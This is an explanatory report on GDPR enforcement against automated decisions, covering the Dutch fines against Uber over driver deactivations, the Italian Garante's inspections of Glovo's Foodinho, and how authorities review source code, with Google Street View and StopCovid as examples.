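Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the CNIL passed the complaints on to the Dutch authority. In January 2021, the CNIL forwarded a supplementary complaint from September 2020, and the Dutch authority notified Uber of an investigation on 16 April 2021. The CNIL worked with the Dutch authority on the checks, the analysis of the evidence and the draft decision, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

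The first fine, of €10 million, concerned transparency. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) records that the investigators finished their report in June 2022. The authority sent it to Uber in July with notice that it intended to act. Uber replied in writing in September and in person in January 2023. The authority then submitted its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and adopted the final decision on 11 December 2023.

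Much of the evidence came from using the app as a driver would. To request a copy of their data, drivers had to go through menus called "Help", "Account and app issues" and "Legal concerns" before reaching the form. The authority also looked at the files Uber sent them, which were CSV files. These store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. In countries such as France and the Netherlands, where people write decimals with a comma, a spreadsheet program may not display such a file as a table, and Uber didn't explain how to fix this. Its notes explaining the values were only in English.

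Uber disputed how the investigators had counted the steps, and said that an average driver could open a CSV file. The authority upheld the violations but agreed with some of the criticism, finding that its investigators had wrongly left several routes to the form out of their assessment. It also accepted that a privacy centre Uber added to the app on 17 February 2022 had ended the violation concerning the form.

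The second fine, of €290 million, followed on 22 July 2024 because Uber had sent drivers' data to the United States without the safeguards the GDPR requires. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024) traces the data mainly through documents, citing Uber's answers to two requests for information, its record of processing activities and a data-sharing agreement between the Dutch and American companies. Uber also explained that a driver's phone sends data directly to servers in the United States. The decision mentions in passing that an average rating below 4.5 out of 5 could formerly lead to exclusion from the platform, but the authority redacted the footnote that would identify the source.

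### The decision on automatic deactivation

The third decision, dated 17 August 2026, concerns what happened to drivers whom Uber's software had flagged. The authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaking Article 22's rules on solely automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

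The authority describes two kinds of automatic deactivation. If the software suspected fraud, it temporarily blocked the driver's account. Sterling's examples of suspected fraud are taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. If customers rated a driver too low, the software also blocked the account temporarily, then permanently if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in both. The effect on drivers was significant because they could not earn money through Uber while blocked. Newman (2026) reports in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* that the authority also found drivers received too little information about the reasons for the decisions to understand and challenge them.

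Uber disputes the decision on several grounds. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. Uber does not appear to deny that the software acted alone in the temporary suspensions, so the argument about those is more likely to be over whether a short suspension affects a driver seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. An hour without work might not, but several days without income surely would. The length of the suspensions could therefore matter a great deal on appeal.

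The authority says that the software sometimes made the decision to permanently deactivate drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated these decisions. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The Reuters version is probably a better indication of what Uber will argue, because it describes a specific denial.

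Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine but not to whether Uber broke the law, and it leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%. PPC Land notes that the authority did not say how it divided the fine between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

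Uber says the authority examined policies the company had dropped years ago, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). Under the ruling in C-768/21, a company that ends a violation can sometimes avoid a penalty. However, that case involved a savings bank that had responded to one employee's misconduct, while the Dutch authority found that Uber's own system had broken the rules over four years.

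Uber has appealed and is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. Newman expects the latest appeal could take several years. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

### Whether anyone read Uber's code

The public summaries of the third decision don't explain how the authority established that no human was involved. The Board's summary doesn't describe the evidence, and the CNIL mentions "checks" without describing them. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Kaamel, points out that the authority had announced the fine without publishing the full decision. The authority may have examined source code, but these accounts don't show that it did, so the case can't serve as an example of a source code review.

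The authority could have proved much of its case without code. Uber's logs might show that an account went offline seconds after a fraud flag, with no employee opening the file in between. The code could show whether the software waited for human approval before blocking an account, which would help establish whether blocking without review was normal or a fault in a few cases.

For the disputed permanent deactivations, source code would probably be less useful than records of individual cases. The code might show that Uber's software sent drivers with low ratings to a review queue, but the authority would need case files and logs from the time, or statements from the reviewers, to find out what happened there.

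## An inspection step by step: the Italian investigation of Glovo's rider platform

Italy's Garante has published its full decision on Foodinho, a business similar to Uber and the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo. *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), decision number 675, records three visits to the company. For each visit, it lists what the inspectors opened on Foodinho's computers and what the company told them about it, so readers can often compare the two.

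### The first inspection, in 2019

The Garante had already inspected Foodinho on 16 and 17 July 2019, on its own initiative. A member of the parent company's legal team took part by telephone from Barcelona. According to the Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), the inspectors looked directly at the platform for managing shops and riders, and at an online spreadsheet of riders' "excellence scores". Riders with a higher score could book shifts earlier. At the time, the score ran from 0 to 100 and covered a rider's last 50 orders. Work in high-demand hours and "productivity" each counted for 35%, customer feedback for 15%, delivered orders for 10% and feedback from shops and restaurants for 5%.

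Foodinho said that its parent, GlovoApp23, had developed the algorithm that assigned orders to riders. Foodinho could set some parameters but could not change the algorithm. In August 2019 it sent the Garante written descriptions of this algorithm and of the one that calculated the score.

In June 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check that its algorithms did not discriminate. This was the authority's first decision on riders, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). A Milan court annulled the decision in April 2022 and held that the court itself could not adjust the fine instead, according to *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*. Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in September 2023 and sent the case back. Foodinho did not resume the case, so the 2021 decision became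 final.

All three visits of the second investigation took place between these two judgments, when Foodinho had a court ruling in its favour. That may partly explain why the company had changed so little.

### December 2022: a message to a dead rider

On 1 October 2022 a Glovo rider, Sebastian Galassi, had a fatal road accident in Florence during a delivery. Two days later, Glovo sent a message to his account saying that it had deactivated the account for "failure to comply with the Terms and Conditions". After newspapers reported this, the Garante opened an investigation and delegated the first two visits to the Guardia di Finanza's special unit for privacy and technological fraud.

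The officers came on 13 and 14 December 2022. Foodinho's head of operations logged in to the Glovo platform and showed them how it worked. A section called Live Map showed the current positions of riders in any city in the world where Glovo operated. Clicking on a rider brought up a phone number, vehicle and shift, and another click opened the rider's documents and past deliveries. The platform still held the documents of riders whose accounts Foodinho had deactivated as far back as 2016. For deliveries since October 2018, it also kept a map of the whole route.

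Galassi's account had the status "DISABLED (Reason-other)". Staff who closed an account had to choose a reason from a list that did not include death. Foodinho said that an employee had deactivated the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then sent the message by mistake. The company later attributed the mistake to human error.

The Garante did not accept that. By Foodinho's own account, the system sent this message whenever an account changed status, whatever the reason, so it had worked as configured. In an internal chat, a manager had told the employee to proceed "as for the others", which suggested that the company had handled earlier cases the same way. The employee didn't know how the system generated the e-mail, because the parent company was responsible for that. The problem also affected living riders, since the message made a deactivation sound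 final even when the rider could still get it reversed.

On 27 December, Foodinho sent the answers it could not give during the visit. It reported that 36,545 riders had delivered at least one order since January 2022, and supplied a table showing how full each work shift had been. It also enclosed an expert report to argue that people, not software, decided on deactivations.

### February and March 2023: 6,369 deactivations

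The officers returned on 28 February and 1 March 2023, and this time an operations analyst searched the platform for them. In 2022, Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 rider accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861. The second figure probably includes repeated blocks of the same account, because it is much higher than the number of active riders and the Garante calls it a number of blocking operations elsewhere in the decision.

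Foodinho described separate procedures for deactivating and blocking riders. A deactivation normally began with an e-mail about suspected fraud or another problem. The rider had six days to reply, and Foodinho suspended the account in the meantime. The operations team then either restored the account or closed it. A block was meant to make a rider do something, such as hand in cash or replace an expired document. The system sent the block notice automatically, and staff became involved when they checked whether the rider had complied.

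The officers also obtained the data behind the expert report, including the text of the database queries used to select it. One query selected only deactivations linked to an operator's e-mail address. If the software had deactivated an account on its own, there would have been no operator to record, and the query would have missed the case. The report therefore could not show whether such deactivations had occurred.

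The experts had also argued that people could handle the workload. They counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The analyst's figure for the full year comes to more than 17 a day. The Garante treated this as a serious discrepancy, though a team of people could surely manage 17 a day too. Its criticism of the figures on new riders' documents seems stronger, because the experts had relied on average speeds, while the detailed data contained peaks well above the speed they considered humanly possible.

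One of the files, a list of deactivations called result.csv, contradicted several of Foodinho's statements:

- Foodinho said it never deactivated riders for declining work. The file gave "REASSIGNMENTS", meaning that a rider had refused or handed back orders, as a reason for some deactivations.
- Foodinho said that "Bad rating" appeared in its systems as a possible reason but that it did not use it in Italy. According to the file, operators had used it.
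- Foodinho said that outside call centres only helped riders to sign up and supported them during deliveries. The file showed that call centre staff had also deactivated many accounts.

In its decision, the Garante reminded the company that false statements to the authority are punishable, but did not accuse it of making any. Some of the contradictions may have arisen because the people answering did not know what colleagues or contractors were doing.

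From this evidence, the Garante concluded that blocks and at least some deactivations were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Foodinho had largely acknowledged this for the blocks. For the deactivations, the Garante relied heavily on the company's duty to prove compliance. Foodinho claimed that staff checked the data manually, but it had no evidence that these checks influenced the outcome. The Garante also cited grounds for deactivation that seemed to leave little to check, such as a rider booking shifts on different days less than a second apart, which suggested a bot. Even in such cases, a person might hear the rider's explanation before closing the account, but Foodinho had to show that this happened.

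### How the excellence score worked

By 2023 Foodinho had changed the excellence score. It now ran from 0 to 5 and covered a rider's last 28 days on the platform. On 1 March the company explained the four parameters to the officers:

- Contribution reflects how many orders the rider delivered.
- No-show reflects how often the rider booked a shift and then failed to check in.
- Customer rating reflects the feedback that customers gave the rider.
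- High-demand slots reflects how much the rider worked in the six busiest hours of the week, usually Saturday and Sunday evenings.

Each parameter also ran from 0 to 5, and its weight depended on the city. The table uses the weights for Florence, which applied to Galassi's account. The rider's scores are invented.

| Parameter | Invented score | Weight in Florence | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
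| Contribution | 4 | 45% | 1.80 |
| No-show | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Customer rating | 3 | 33% | 0.99 |
| High-demand slots | 2 | 17% | 0.34 |
| Total | | 100% | 3.38 |

The system then rescaled the total against those of all other riders in the city. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lowest total in Florence is 2.0 and the highest is 4.5. The lowest becomes 0, the highest becomes 5, and this rider gets (3.38 − 2.0) ÷ (4.5 − 2.0) × 5 = 2.76. The real score also gave more weight to recent days, which this example leaves out.

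Because of the rescaling, a rider's score could fall even if their own work stayed the same. If the weakest riders in the example improved until the lowest total was 3.0, this rider would drop from 2.76 to 1.27. With these weights, never missing a shift earns only 0.25 points before rescaling, while one more point of customer rating adds 0.33. Riders could not see which customer or order had produced a bad rating, so the Garante thought it extremely difficult for them to contest one.

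Bookings opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 16:00, and riders with higher scores had priority, so a low score mattered only if the good shifts filled up. Foodinho said that riders freely chose when to work, but its own table listed many shifts that were 100% full, including some every day in Rome and Milan. The Garante concluded that the score significantly affected how much work riders could get, which met Article 22's requirement of a significant effect.

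Foodinho argued that its staff intervened in the system, and its experts had counted 198 manual changes in Italy over seven days. The Garante replied that these were changes to scores and shifts, and that the experts hadn't examined how the system assigned the scores.

The Garante accepted that Foodinho's contracts with its riders could justify automated decisions, but it found a violation because the company had not given riders the safeguards that such decisions require. A Palermo court had gone further in November 2023 and ruled that three of the four parameters, all except customer rating, were discriminatory. Foodinho told the Garante in February 2024 that it intended to drop the rescaling.

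The decision doesn't describe any attempt to recalculate a real rider's score from the underlying data, so the formula comes from Foodinho's own account. Inspectors did look at the table of excellence scores on their next visit.

### July 2023: a rating that nobody could explain

On 7 July 2023 the Garante received a report about how the riders' app, Glovo Couriers, handled their data. It arranged a third visit for 26 and 27 July. This visit was much more technical and focused on the app's backend, the part that runs on servers and exchanges data with riders' phones.

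Among the data that passed between the app and the backend, the inspectors found the excellence score and also a separate value called "rating". Foodinho's representatives said they did not know what it meant. The inspectors then investigated it in several steps:

1. They opened the databases through the backend and viewed the fields stored about each rider, as well as the table of excellence scores. At this point, the record of the visit describes the rating as a variable that the excellence score uses.
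2. They opened another table, courier_rating, which contained values calculated from users' feedback. They filtered it for riders in Italy and exported the result.
3. Foodinho now gave a different explanation. The values in the table, between 0 and 1, belonged to a business model called "flex" that it did not use in Italy, although the system calculated them for Italian riders anyway. The rating in the app was a leftover from a version abandoned in 2021, and the backend had since given every rider a fixed value of 4.5.
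4. To check this, the inspectors sent a request to the backend with an operations employee's login and read the response. It gave the rating as 4.5.

The response supported Foodinho's explanation, but it could not show that every rider had the same value or that this had been true since 2021. To show that, the inspectors would have needed many more responses, old records or the code that set the value. This gap hardly mattered here, because Foodinho had already admitted that it stored a meaningless number about each rider.

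Foodinho later argued that the fixed value did no harm because it was meaningless and identical for everyone. The Garante found that the company had processed inaccurate and unnecessary data, and it regarded Foodinho's ignorance of the rating as serious negligence. Foodinho removed the fixed value in January 2024.

### What the app sent to other companies

The app also contained software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code from other companies. Braze sent messages to riders, Google's Firebase reported crashes, and mParticle combined data about how riders used the app. In the backend, the inspectors saw that all three received the rider's ID. Braze also received the rider's e-mail address and phone number, and Firebase received details of the phone and its operating system.

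Foodinho warned them that the SDKs might transmit further data. A check of the backend can easily miss this, because an SDK can send data from the phone straight to the company that made it. Foodinho's technical teams looked into the matter and reported the results on 15 September 2023:

- mParticle also received riders' last known location and data about their behaviour in the app.
- A setting that shared riders' precise location with Braze had been on permanently. Foodinho corrected it on 22 August 2023.
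- Nobody had fully removed the code of Firebase Analytics, a product Foodinho no longer used, and it might still have been sending rider IDs and other data to Google.

Some of the most damaging evidence about data sharing with third parties came from Foodinho itself, in answer to the inspectors' questions. The Garante found that the app had sent riders' locations to Google Maps and Braze without the riders' knowledge when they were not working. Until 22 August 2023, the app did this even when it was not active.

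Outside researchers had found similar problems by studying the app on a phone. EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights* describes the work of Reversing.works, a group that takes apps apart to see what they do. The researchers posed as a courier and ran the app on a modified version of Android that revealed the app's hidden behaviour. They found that it tracked riders in the background outside working hours. By analysing network traffic, they also found that it shared riders' movements and activities with undisclosed third parties. In November 2023, the European Trade Union Institute published an account of the case by Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues, *Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems*.

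Reversing.works says that the Garante's investigation confirmed its discovery, and the findings overlap closely. It is less clear whether the researchers caused the July visit. The Garante does not say who sent the 7 July report, and it relied on the backend and Foodinho's answers as evidence, without citing the traffic analysis.

Traffic analysis shows what data leaves a phone during a test, without relying on the company's word. It does not show what happens to the data on the company's servers or how long a setting has been on. An authority can demand that information, and can use traffic analysis to work out what to ask for.

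### No sign of a source code review

The Garante's decision does not mention any review of the app's or the platform's source code. The inspectors worked with screens, database tables, exported data and backend responses. The only code the Garante quotes is part of a database query used for the expert report, and that query was not part of the software that managed the riders.

The evidence was enough for most of the findings, but it was weakest on the algorithm that assigned orders. In December 2022 Foodinho listed five inputs to this algorithm: the rider's vehicle, the rider's position, the distance to the pick-up point, the distance from there to the customer, and the phone's battery level. In July 2023 it gave a different list, which also included orders already assigned from the same shop and the amount of cash the rider was carrying. The Garante used the first list in its reasoning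 and did not discuss the difference.

The source code would probably have settled which inputs the algorithm used, but the conclusion that software assigned the orders would be the same, because it is consistent with both lists of inputs.

### Foodinho's objections

The Garante notified Foodinho of the alleged violations on 11 October 2023. The company replied in writing in December, attended a hearing that month and sent further submissions in 2024.

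Foodinho first objected that the Garante had no jurisdiction, because its Spanish parent owned the platform and determined how it worked. The Garante answered that Foodinho was the controller for riders in Italy. Foodinho signed the contracts with them, its privacy notice named it as controller, and a 2019 agreement made the parent a processor. The Court of Cassation had taken the same view in its ruling on the 2021 decision. Glovo's current privacy notice for Italian couriers also presents Foodinho as the company that decides how to use their data.

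The Garante also rejected the idea that the Spanish authority should take over under the procedure for cross-border cases, because it was examining only what an Italian company did with data about people who worked in Italy. In the earlier investigation, it had found some cross-border processing and informed the Spanish authority.

Foodinho lost this argument, but the parent's role still limited what the Garante learned. The Garante counted 321 people working for Foodinho who could open Live Map, and asked how many people across the Glovo platform could view riders in other countries. Foodinho refused to answer, saying the question concerned the parent and other group companies. The decision notes the refusal but contains no figure.

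Foodinho's second objection was double jeopardy, the rule against punishing somebody twice for the same conduct. It called the new investigation a "photocopy" of the one from 2019. The Garante replied that the two cases concerned different periods, partly different riders and partly different processing. For example, Foodinho had not used facial recognition in 2019, and the first decision hadn't dealt with account deactivations or data sent to third parties. Foodinho had listed several of these differences in a table attached to its own defence. The Garante's answer seems right, since otherwise a company could pay one fine and continue as before.

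The company also argued that its riders were self-employed, so employment law did not apply and riders could validly consent to marketing messages. The Garante said it did not need to classify the riders, because Italian law extends the relevant protections to people whose work a platform organises. It added that consent is rarely free when one side has much more power. The dispute over the riders' status continues in the labour courts. Sky TG24's *Glovo, i rider vanno pagati anche durante attesa* (2026) reports that a Turin court recognised a dismissed Foodinho rider as a permanent full-time employee in September 2026.

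### The fine, the orders and what followed

The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million and treated the 2021 decision as an aggravating factor because the company had made no significant changes since. It considered only Foodinho's own turnover when it set the amount, although the German company Delivery Hero had bought the Glovo group in 2022 (Eurofound, 2024). Foodinho could settle the case by paying half the fine before the deadline for an appeal.

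The Garante also banned facial recognition of riders. Foodinho had used software from the American company Jumio to compare riders' selfies with their identity documents, to stop riders from lending their accounts to others. Bugs sometimes closed the app during a check and the backend recorded a failed attempt, so Foodinho risked blocking riders who had done nothing wrong. The company suspended the checks in July 2022 and began testing them again in February 2023. The Garante found that no Italian law allowed the checks, and noted that deliveries had continued without them for more than seven months.

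Foodinho had 30 days to delete the biometric data. Most of the other orders had to be carried out, or at least begun, within 60 days. Among other things, Foodinho had to:

- give riders a way to contest automated decisions and reach a human, and train staff who could overrule the algorithm;
- check regularly that its algorithms produced correct results, finishing the first check within 90 days of starting it;
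- prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback, and check this again whenever it changed how the score used feedback;
- find out exactly which data the app exchanged with other companies through their SDKs;
- switch off GPS tracking when the app was in the background, and display an icon whenever GPS was on.

There appears to be no public record of an appeal. *Foodinho Srl*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, lists the full €5 million and ranks it fourth among 213 employment-related fines.

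The Garante had also ordered Foodinho to set retention periods that matched its purposes, because Foodinho kept most rider data for ten years. In January 2026 Glovo's general manager for Italy told a Milan court that the company had deleted all its data on riders' shifts, starting on 19 May 2025, on its privacy officer's instructions. According to LaPresse (2026), four riders were suing Foodinho for back pay from 2019 to 2025, and the company could no longer produce the shift and incentive records the judge had requested. Foodinho said the data had ceased to exist after it abolished the incentive system. LaPresse does not link the deletion to the Garante's order. The files that officers copied in 2022 and 2023 may now be some of the best remaining evidence of how the system treated riders.

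## Source code review: how it is done and when authorities have done it

A source code review could have shown which inputs Foodinho's algorithm used to assign orders to riders. The GDPR does not prescribe a method for such a review, so each authority has to choose its own.

A detailed source code review from 2010 is public and offers a useful model. Google's Street View cars photographed streets and recorded nearby Wi-Fi networks, which Google wanted to map. The cars also stored pieces of what people were sending over unencrypted networks. Google's law firm, Perkins Coie, hired the forensics company Stroz Friedberg to examine the program responsible, called gslite. Stroz Friedberg's *Source Code Analysis of gstumbler* (2010) covers about 32 source code files. Three reviewers worked on the report, which is dated two weeks after the first files arrived.

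### Fixing the question

A code review needs a clearly defined question about what the program does. Stroz Friedberg had to find out which parts of the wireless traffic gslite captured, analysed and wrote to disk. This question has a technical answer, and it also let the reviewers leave aside irrelevant code, such as standard Google libraries that gslite used for routine tasks.

In the city's case, a good question would be whether the program can stop a payment before a caseworker has acted. The reviewer can search for every place where the code stops a payment, then trace back from each one to see what has to happen before it.

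### Obtaining the code

The authority should ask for the repository, the archive where developers keep the code and a record of every change to it. The reviewer needs that record because the company may have changed the program many times since the events under investigation. If a payment stopped on 3 March, the reviewer needs the version that ran that day.

The reviewer also needs several things that may not be in the repository:

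- the build instructions, which list the tools and commands that turn the source code into a running program;
- the outside libraries that the program uses, with their version numbers;
- the configuration files and the scripts that start the program;
- a description of the database, and any learned model that the program loads;
- an engineer who can answer questions.

Stroz Friedberg received the current and earlier versions of the scripts that started gslite, but only the current version of gslite's own code. It read the program's modification history and saw no significant change in how gslite handled wireless data. Its inventory of files supports this. The file containing the rule on what to discard was last modified on 31 October 2006, so the rule had probably been unchanged for more than three years. An authority should still ask for the old versions, because a modification history may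 contain little more than the developers' own short descriptions.

### Checking that this is the code that ran

A company could hand over the wrong version by mistake, or a cleaned-up version on purpose. Reviewers guard against this with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash. Stroz Friedberg listed a hash for each file it reviewed, so anyone with a copy of the files can check that they match the ones it reviewed. It used a formula called SHA-1, but researchers have since created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a reviewer today would use a newer formula such as SHA-256.

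These hashes identify the source code, but they don't show what ran on the cars. Google wrote gslite in C++, so the cars ran a compiled version with its own hash. The reviewer therefore builds the program from the source code and compares its hash with that of the file on the machine under investigation. If the hashes match, the reviewer has the right source code.

If the hashes differ, the company hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Many build tools insert the time or the name of a folder into the finished program, so even the same engineer on the same computer gets a slightly different file each time. Developers can remove these variations to create a reproducible build, in which the same source code, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. Without one, the reviewer may have to watch the company's engineers build the program or explain each difference between the two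 files.

Stroz Friedberg does not describe a comparison of this kind. It states its "understanding" that Google had supplied the latest version in use on the cars as of 6 May 2010. It also relied on Google's word that nobody had modified Kismet, the open-source program that received the wireless signals and passed them to gslite.

The data protection authority in Hamburg tested a Street View car in a controlled environment with simulated wireless networks. *Germany Finds Kismet, Custom Code In Google Car*, a Slashdot post by theodp, quotes the authority's statement that Google's own components were available only as machine-readable binary code, which made it impossible to analyse the internal processing. "Impossible" may be too strong, since specialists can reconstruct a lot from a compiled program, but the work is slow and the result is hard to read. Stroz Friedberg had the source code,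 but only Google's word that the cars ran it. Someone with both the source code and the program from a car could have tried to check whether they matched.

Matching source code to the software in use is harder when a company runs the software on its own servers. The company may install new versions several times a day, and different servers may run different versions at once. An authority would also need the deployment log, which records when and where each version went live.

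### Following the data

The central part of a review is to follow personal data from the point where they enter the program to the point where it stores, sends or deletes them. For gslite, Stroz Friedberg traced this path:

1. The car's wireless card picked up every transmission it could, whoever it was meant for. Kismet passed these to gslite.
2. gslite split each transmission, called a frame, into a header and a body. The header contains technical details, such as the unique number of a router. The body may contain part of an e-mail or the address of a web page.
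3. gslite checked a marker in the header that indicates whether the network uses encryption. If it did, gslite deleted the body of any frame carrying people's communications.
4. gslite added the time and the car's approximate position.
5. It wrote everything that remained to a hard drive, including the bodies of frames from unencrypted networks.

The program stored the contents of people's communications but did not analyse them. Stroz Friedberg also checked the third step against the technical standard for Wi-Fi, to make sure that gslite read the encryption marker from the right place. If it had read the wrong part of the header, it might have stored data from encrypted networks too, even though the code appeared to discard that data.

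A program's settings can change what its code does. gslite had four settings for discarding data, each with a default value in the code. By default, it discarded the bodies of encrypted frames and kept everything else. But an instruction given when the program started could override any of these defaults, so the reviewers also had to read the scripts that started it. The scripts left the defaults in place until 6 May 2010, when Google changed the script so that the cars no longer captured any frames of the type that carries communications. An authority could not have told from the source code alone whether the cars were storing people's communications on a particular day.

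The reviewers also had to work out whether suspicious lines could ever have an effect. Stroz Friedberg found that one line in gslite wrote a whole frame to an error log, whether or not the network was encrypted, but only when the frame was too short to have a complete header. The line had looked like a second way for private data to reach the hard drive, but a frame that short could not contain a body. Stroz Friedberg also found old functions that nothing in the program used any more. In the city's program, a function that reads recipients' nationality would deserve a close look, but it would prove little if the program never called it.

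The code also could not show how much private data Google had collected. The cars were often moving, and Kismet switched radio channels five times a second. In the United States, which has 11 channels, it returned to each one two seconds after leaving it. Stroz Friedberg concluded that the code alone could not show how complete the captured communications were. Finding out would have required examining the hard drives, and the Hamburg authority was waiting for one when it tested the car.

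### What a few lines can prove

Suppose that a reviewer finds the following in the city's program. The code is invented and simplified.

```
every night at 02:00:
    limit = database.read("suspension_limit")
    for each recipient in active_recipients:
        score = model.score(recipient)
        if score > limit:
            payments.suspend(recipient)
            letters.send(recipient, "payment stopped")
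            review_queue.add(recipient)
```

The most important lines are the last three, which suspend the payment, send the letter and only then put the case in the queue for a caseworker. The program does not wait for a person between the comparison with the limit and the suspension. If this code ran, that would be strong evidence that the suspension was a solely automated decision under Article 22, even if a caseworker later restored the payment.

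The reviewer would still have to check several points outside these lines:

- The limit is in a database. If scores run from 0 to 100, a limit of 80 would affect some recipients and a limit of 100 would affect nobody. The reviewer needs the value on the night in question, which may differ from today's.
- The function `payments.suspend` is somewhere else, perhaps in another company's system. Its name suggests that it stops the payment, but it might only create a proposal that an official has to approve.
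- The score comes from a learned model, so these lines don't explain why one recipient scores higher than another.
- Only the logs can show that the program ran that night and that it suspended this recipient.

Now suppose that the code in the repository is slightly different:

```
        if score > limit:
            answer = review_queue.ask(recipient, settings.wait_days)
            if answer is not "reject":
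                payments.suspend(recipient)
```

This version prompts a caseworker before it suspends a payment and waits the number of days specified in the settings. It then suspends the payment unless the caseworker has rejected the suspension. The payment therefore stops even if nobody opens the file, although the city could present the prompt as proof that a human decides. If the waiting time is set to zero, nobody has a chance to object.

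The code shows that a human can intervene but that the program can also act without one. The authority would have to count the caseworkers' answers in the logs to find out which usually happened. If the city suspended 400 payments in a month and caseworkers answered in 12 of those cases, the program made most of the suspensions without human intervention.

### Recording the findings

The authority has to expect the company to challenge its decision and judges to examine the facts. Another expert should therefore be able to repeat each step of the review and get the same result. This requires recording at least the name and hash of each file, the version, the line numbers, the settings in force at the time and any assumptions the reviewer made.

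Stroz Friedberg's report prints the decisive lines of code with the file name and line numbers, and it usually identifies the points on which it relied on Google. A reader can therefore accept its account of the encryption check and still doubt that Google supplied the right version of the code.

Inspectors can avoid some later disputes by calculating the hashes on site, in front of the company's staff, and recording them in the inspection report that both sides sign. They can then keep one copy of the code untouched and work on another. Showing the company the technical findings before drawing legal conclusions from them also helps. An engineer may be able to point out that a certain line never runs, and it is better for the authority to learn this before the court hearing.

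Source code cannot prove a finding as broad as "The program suspends payments without human involvement". A more careful finding would be that a particular version, with the limit stored in the database on 3 March, suspends a payment before a caseworker sees the case, and that the log records such a suspension for the complainant that night.

### Who saw the Street View code

Google paid Stroz Friedberg by the hour, although the firm said it had no stake in the outcome. The report is more credible because its main finding, which confirmed that the program stored private communications, was unfavorable to Google. But Google chose which files to provide, so the completeness of the review depended on that choice.

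Google sent the finished report to the interested data protection authorities, according to a company notice reproduced by beSpacific, a legal research site. The report gave them an expert's description of the code, not the code itself, so they could not use it to check a file that the reviewers had skipped or to compare the reviewed program with the one on a car.

In its investigation of Wi-Fi data collection by Google's Street View cars, the CNIL asked Google for the parts of the program that led to the collection. It carried out seven on-site inspections between December 2009 and August 2010, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, but still learned some facts only from press releases. It sent Google a formal notice on 26 May 2010 and fined it €100,000 in March 2011. In its statement on the fine, *Google "Street View"*, the CNIL complained that Google had still not provided the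 parts of the program it had requested. EDRi reported that Yann Padova, then the CNIL's executive director, also mentioned "the source code of all devices in the Google cars" among the things Google had withheld.

The private firm therefore received the code within days, while the French authority, the CNIL, still did not have what it had asked for after more than nine months and several visits. The CNIL had presumably seen Stroz Friedberg's report by the time it fined Google, but evidently did not accept the report as a substitute. The fine also covered other violations, including Google's refusal to declare its location service Latitude to the CNIL, so it doesn't show how much Google was fined for withholding the code. This was before the GDPR, when the maximum fines were much lower.

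People also disagreed about what the review proved. Squire Patton Boggs described the collection as unintentional and the result of a programming error. The campaign group Privacy International, also quoted by beSpacific, read the same report as proof "beyond reasonable doubt" that Google had intended to store the data. The code does not support the idea of a malfunction, because the program followed a rule somebody had written to delete the contents of encrypted communications and keep the rest. But the rule shows only what its developer wanted the program to do, not whether managers knew or whether anybody had considered the law.

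The evidence on those questions came later, from other sources. The US Federal Communications Commission had also investigated, and in 2012 Google released the commission's report without redactions. The Laboratorium's *Google's Wardriving* (2012) notes that the engineer, whom the New York Times had identified as Marius Milner, had thought about the ethics and legality of recording the contents of communications, and seemed to have read some legal scholarship on it. An authority that wants to prove intent or negligence therefore needs e-mails, design documents and interviews as well as code. When setting a fine under the GDPR, an authority must consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent.

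### StopCovid: public code, but no documented review

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, did not have to force the release of the source code for StopCovid, the country's contact-tracing app. The app, launched on 2 June 2020, was meant to alert people who had spent more than 15 minutes within a metre of someone who later tested positive for Covid-19, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. In an opinion before the launch, the CNIL recommended access to the entire source code of both the app and the server. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, a minister told parliament that the government had published more than 30,000 lines of code.

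Publishing the source code lets outside experts look for faults and spares the authority a dispute over access. Someone must still check which version is running. An expert can try to match the published code to the app on a phone, but outsiders can't see what is installed on the government's server. The minister also mentioned a planned oversight committee whose members, including parliamentarians, would be able to order audits of the server.

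The CNIL inspected the system in June and on 20 July gave the health ministry one month to correct several faults. Privacy International's *CNIL finds French contact tracing app in violation of GDPR* lists three:

- The app did not properly limit its processing to contacts who had been close to the infected person.
- The privacy policy was not specific enough about the data and who received them.
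- The impact assessment left out a Google "captcha", a test that checks whether a user is human.

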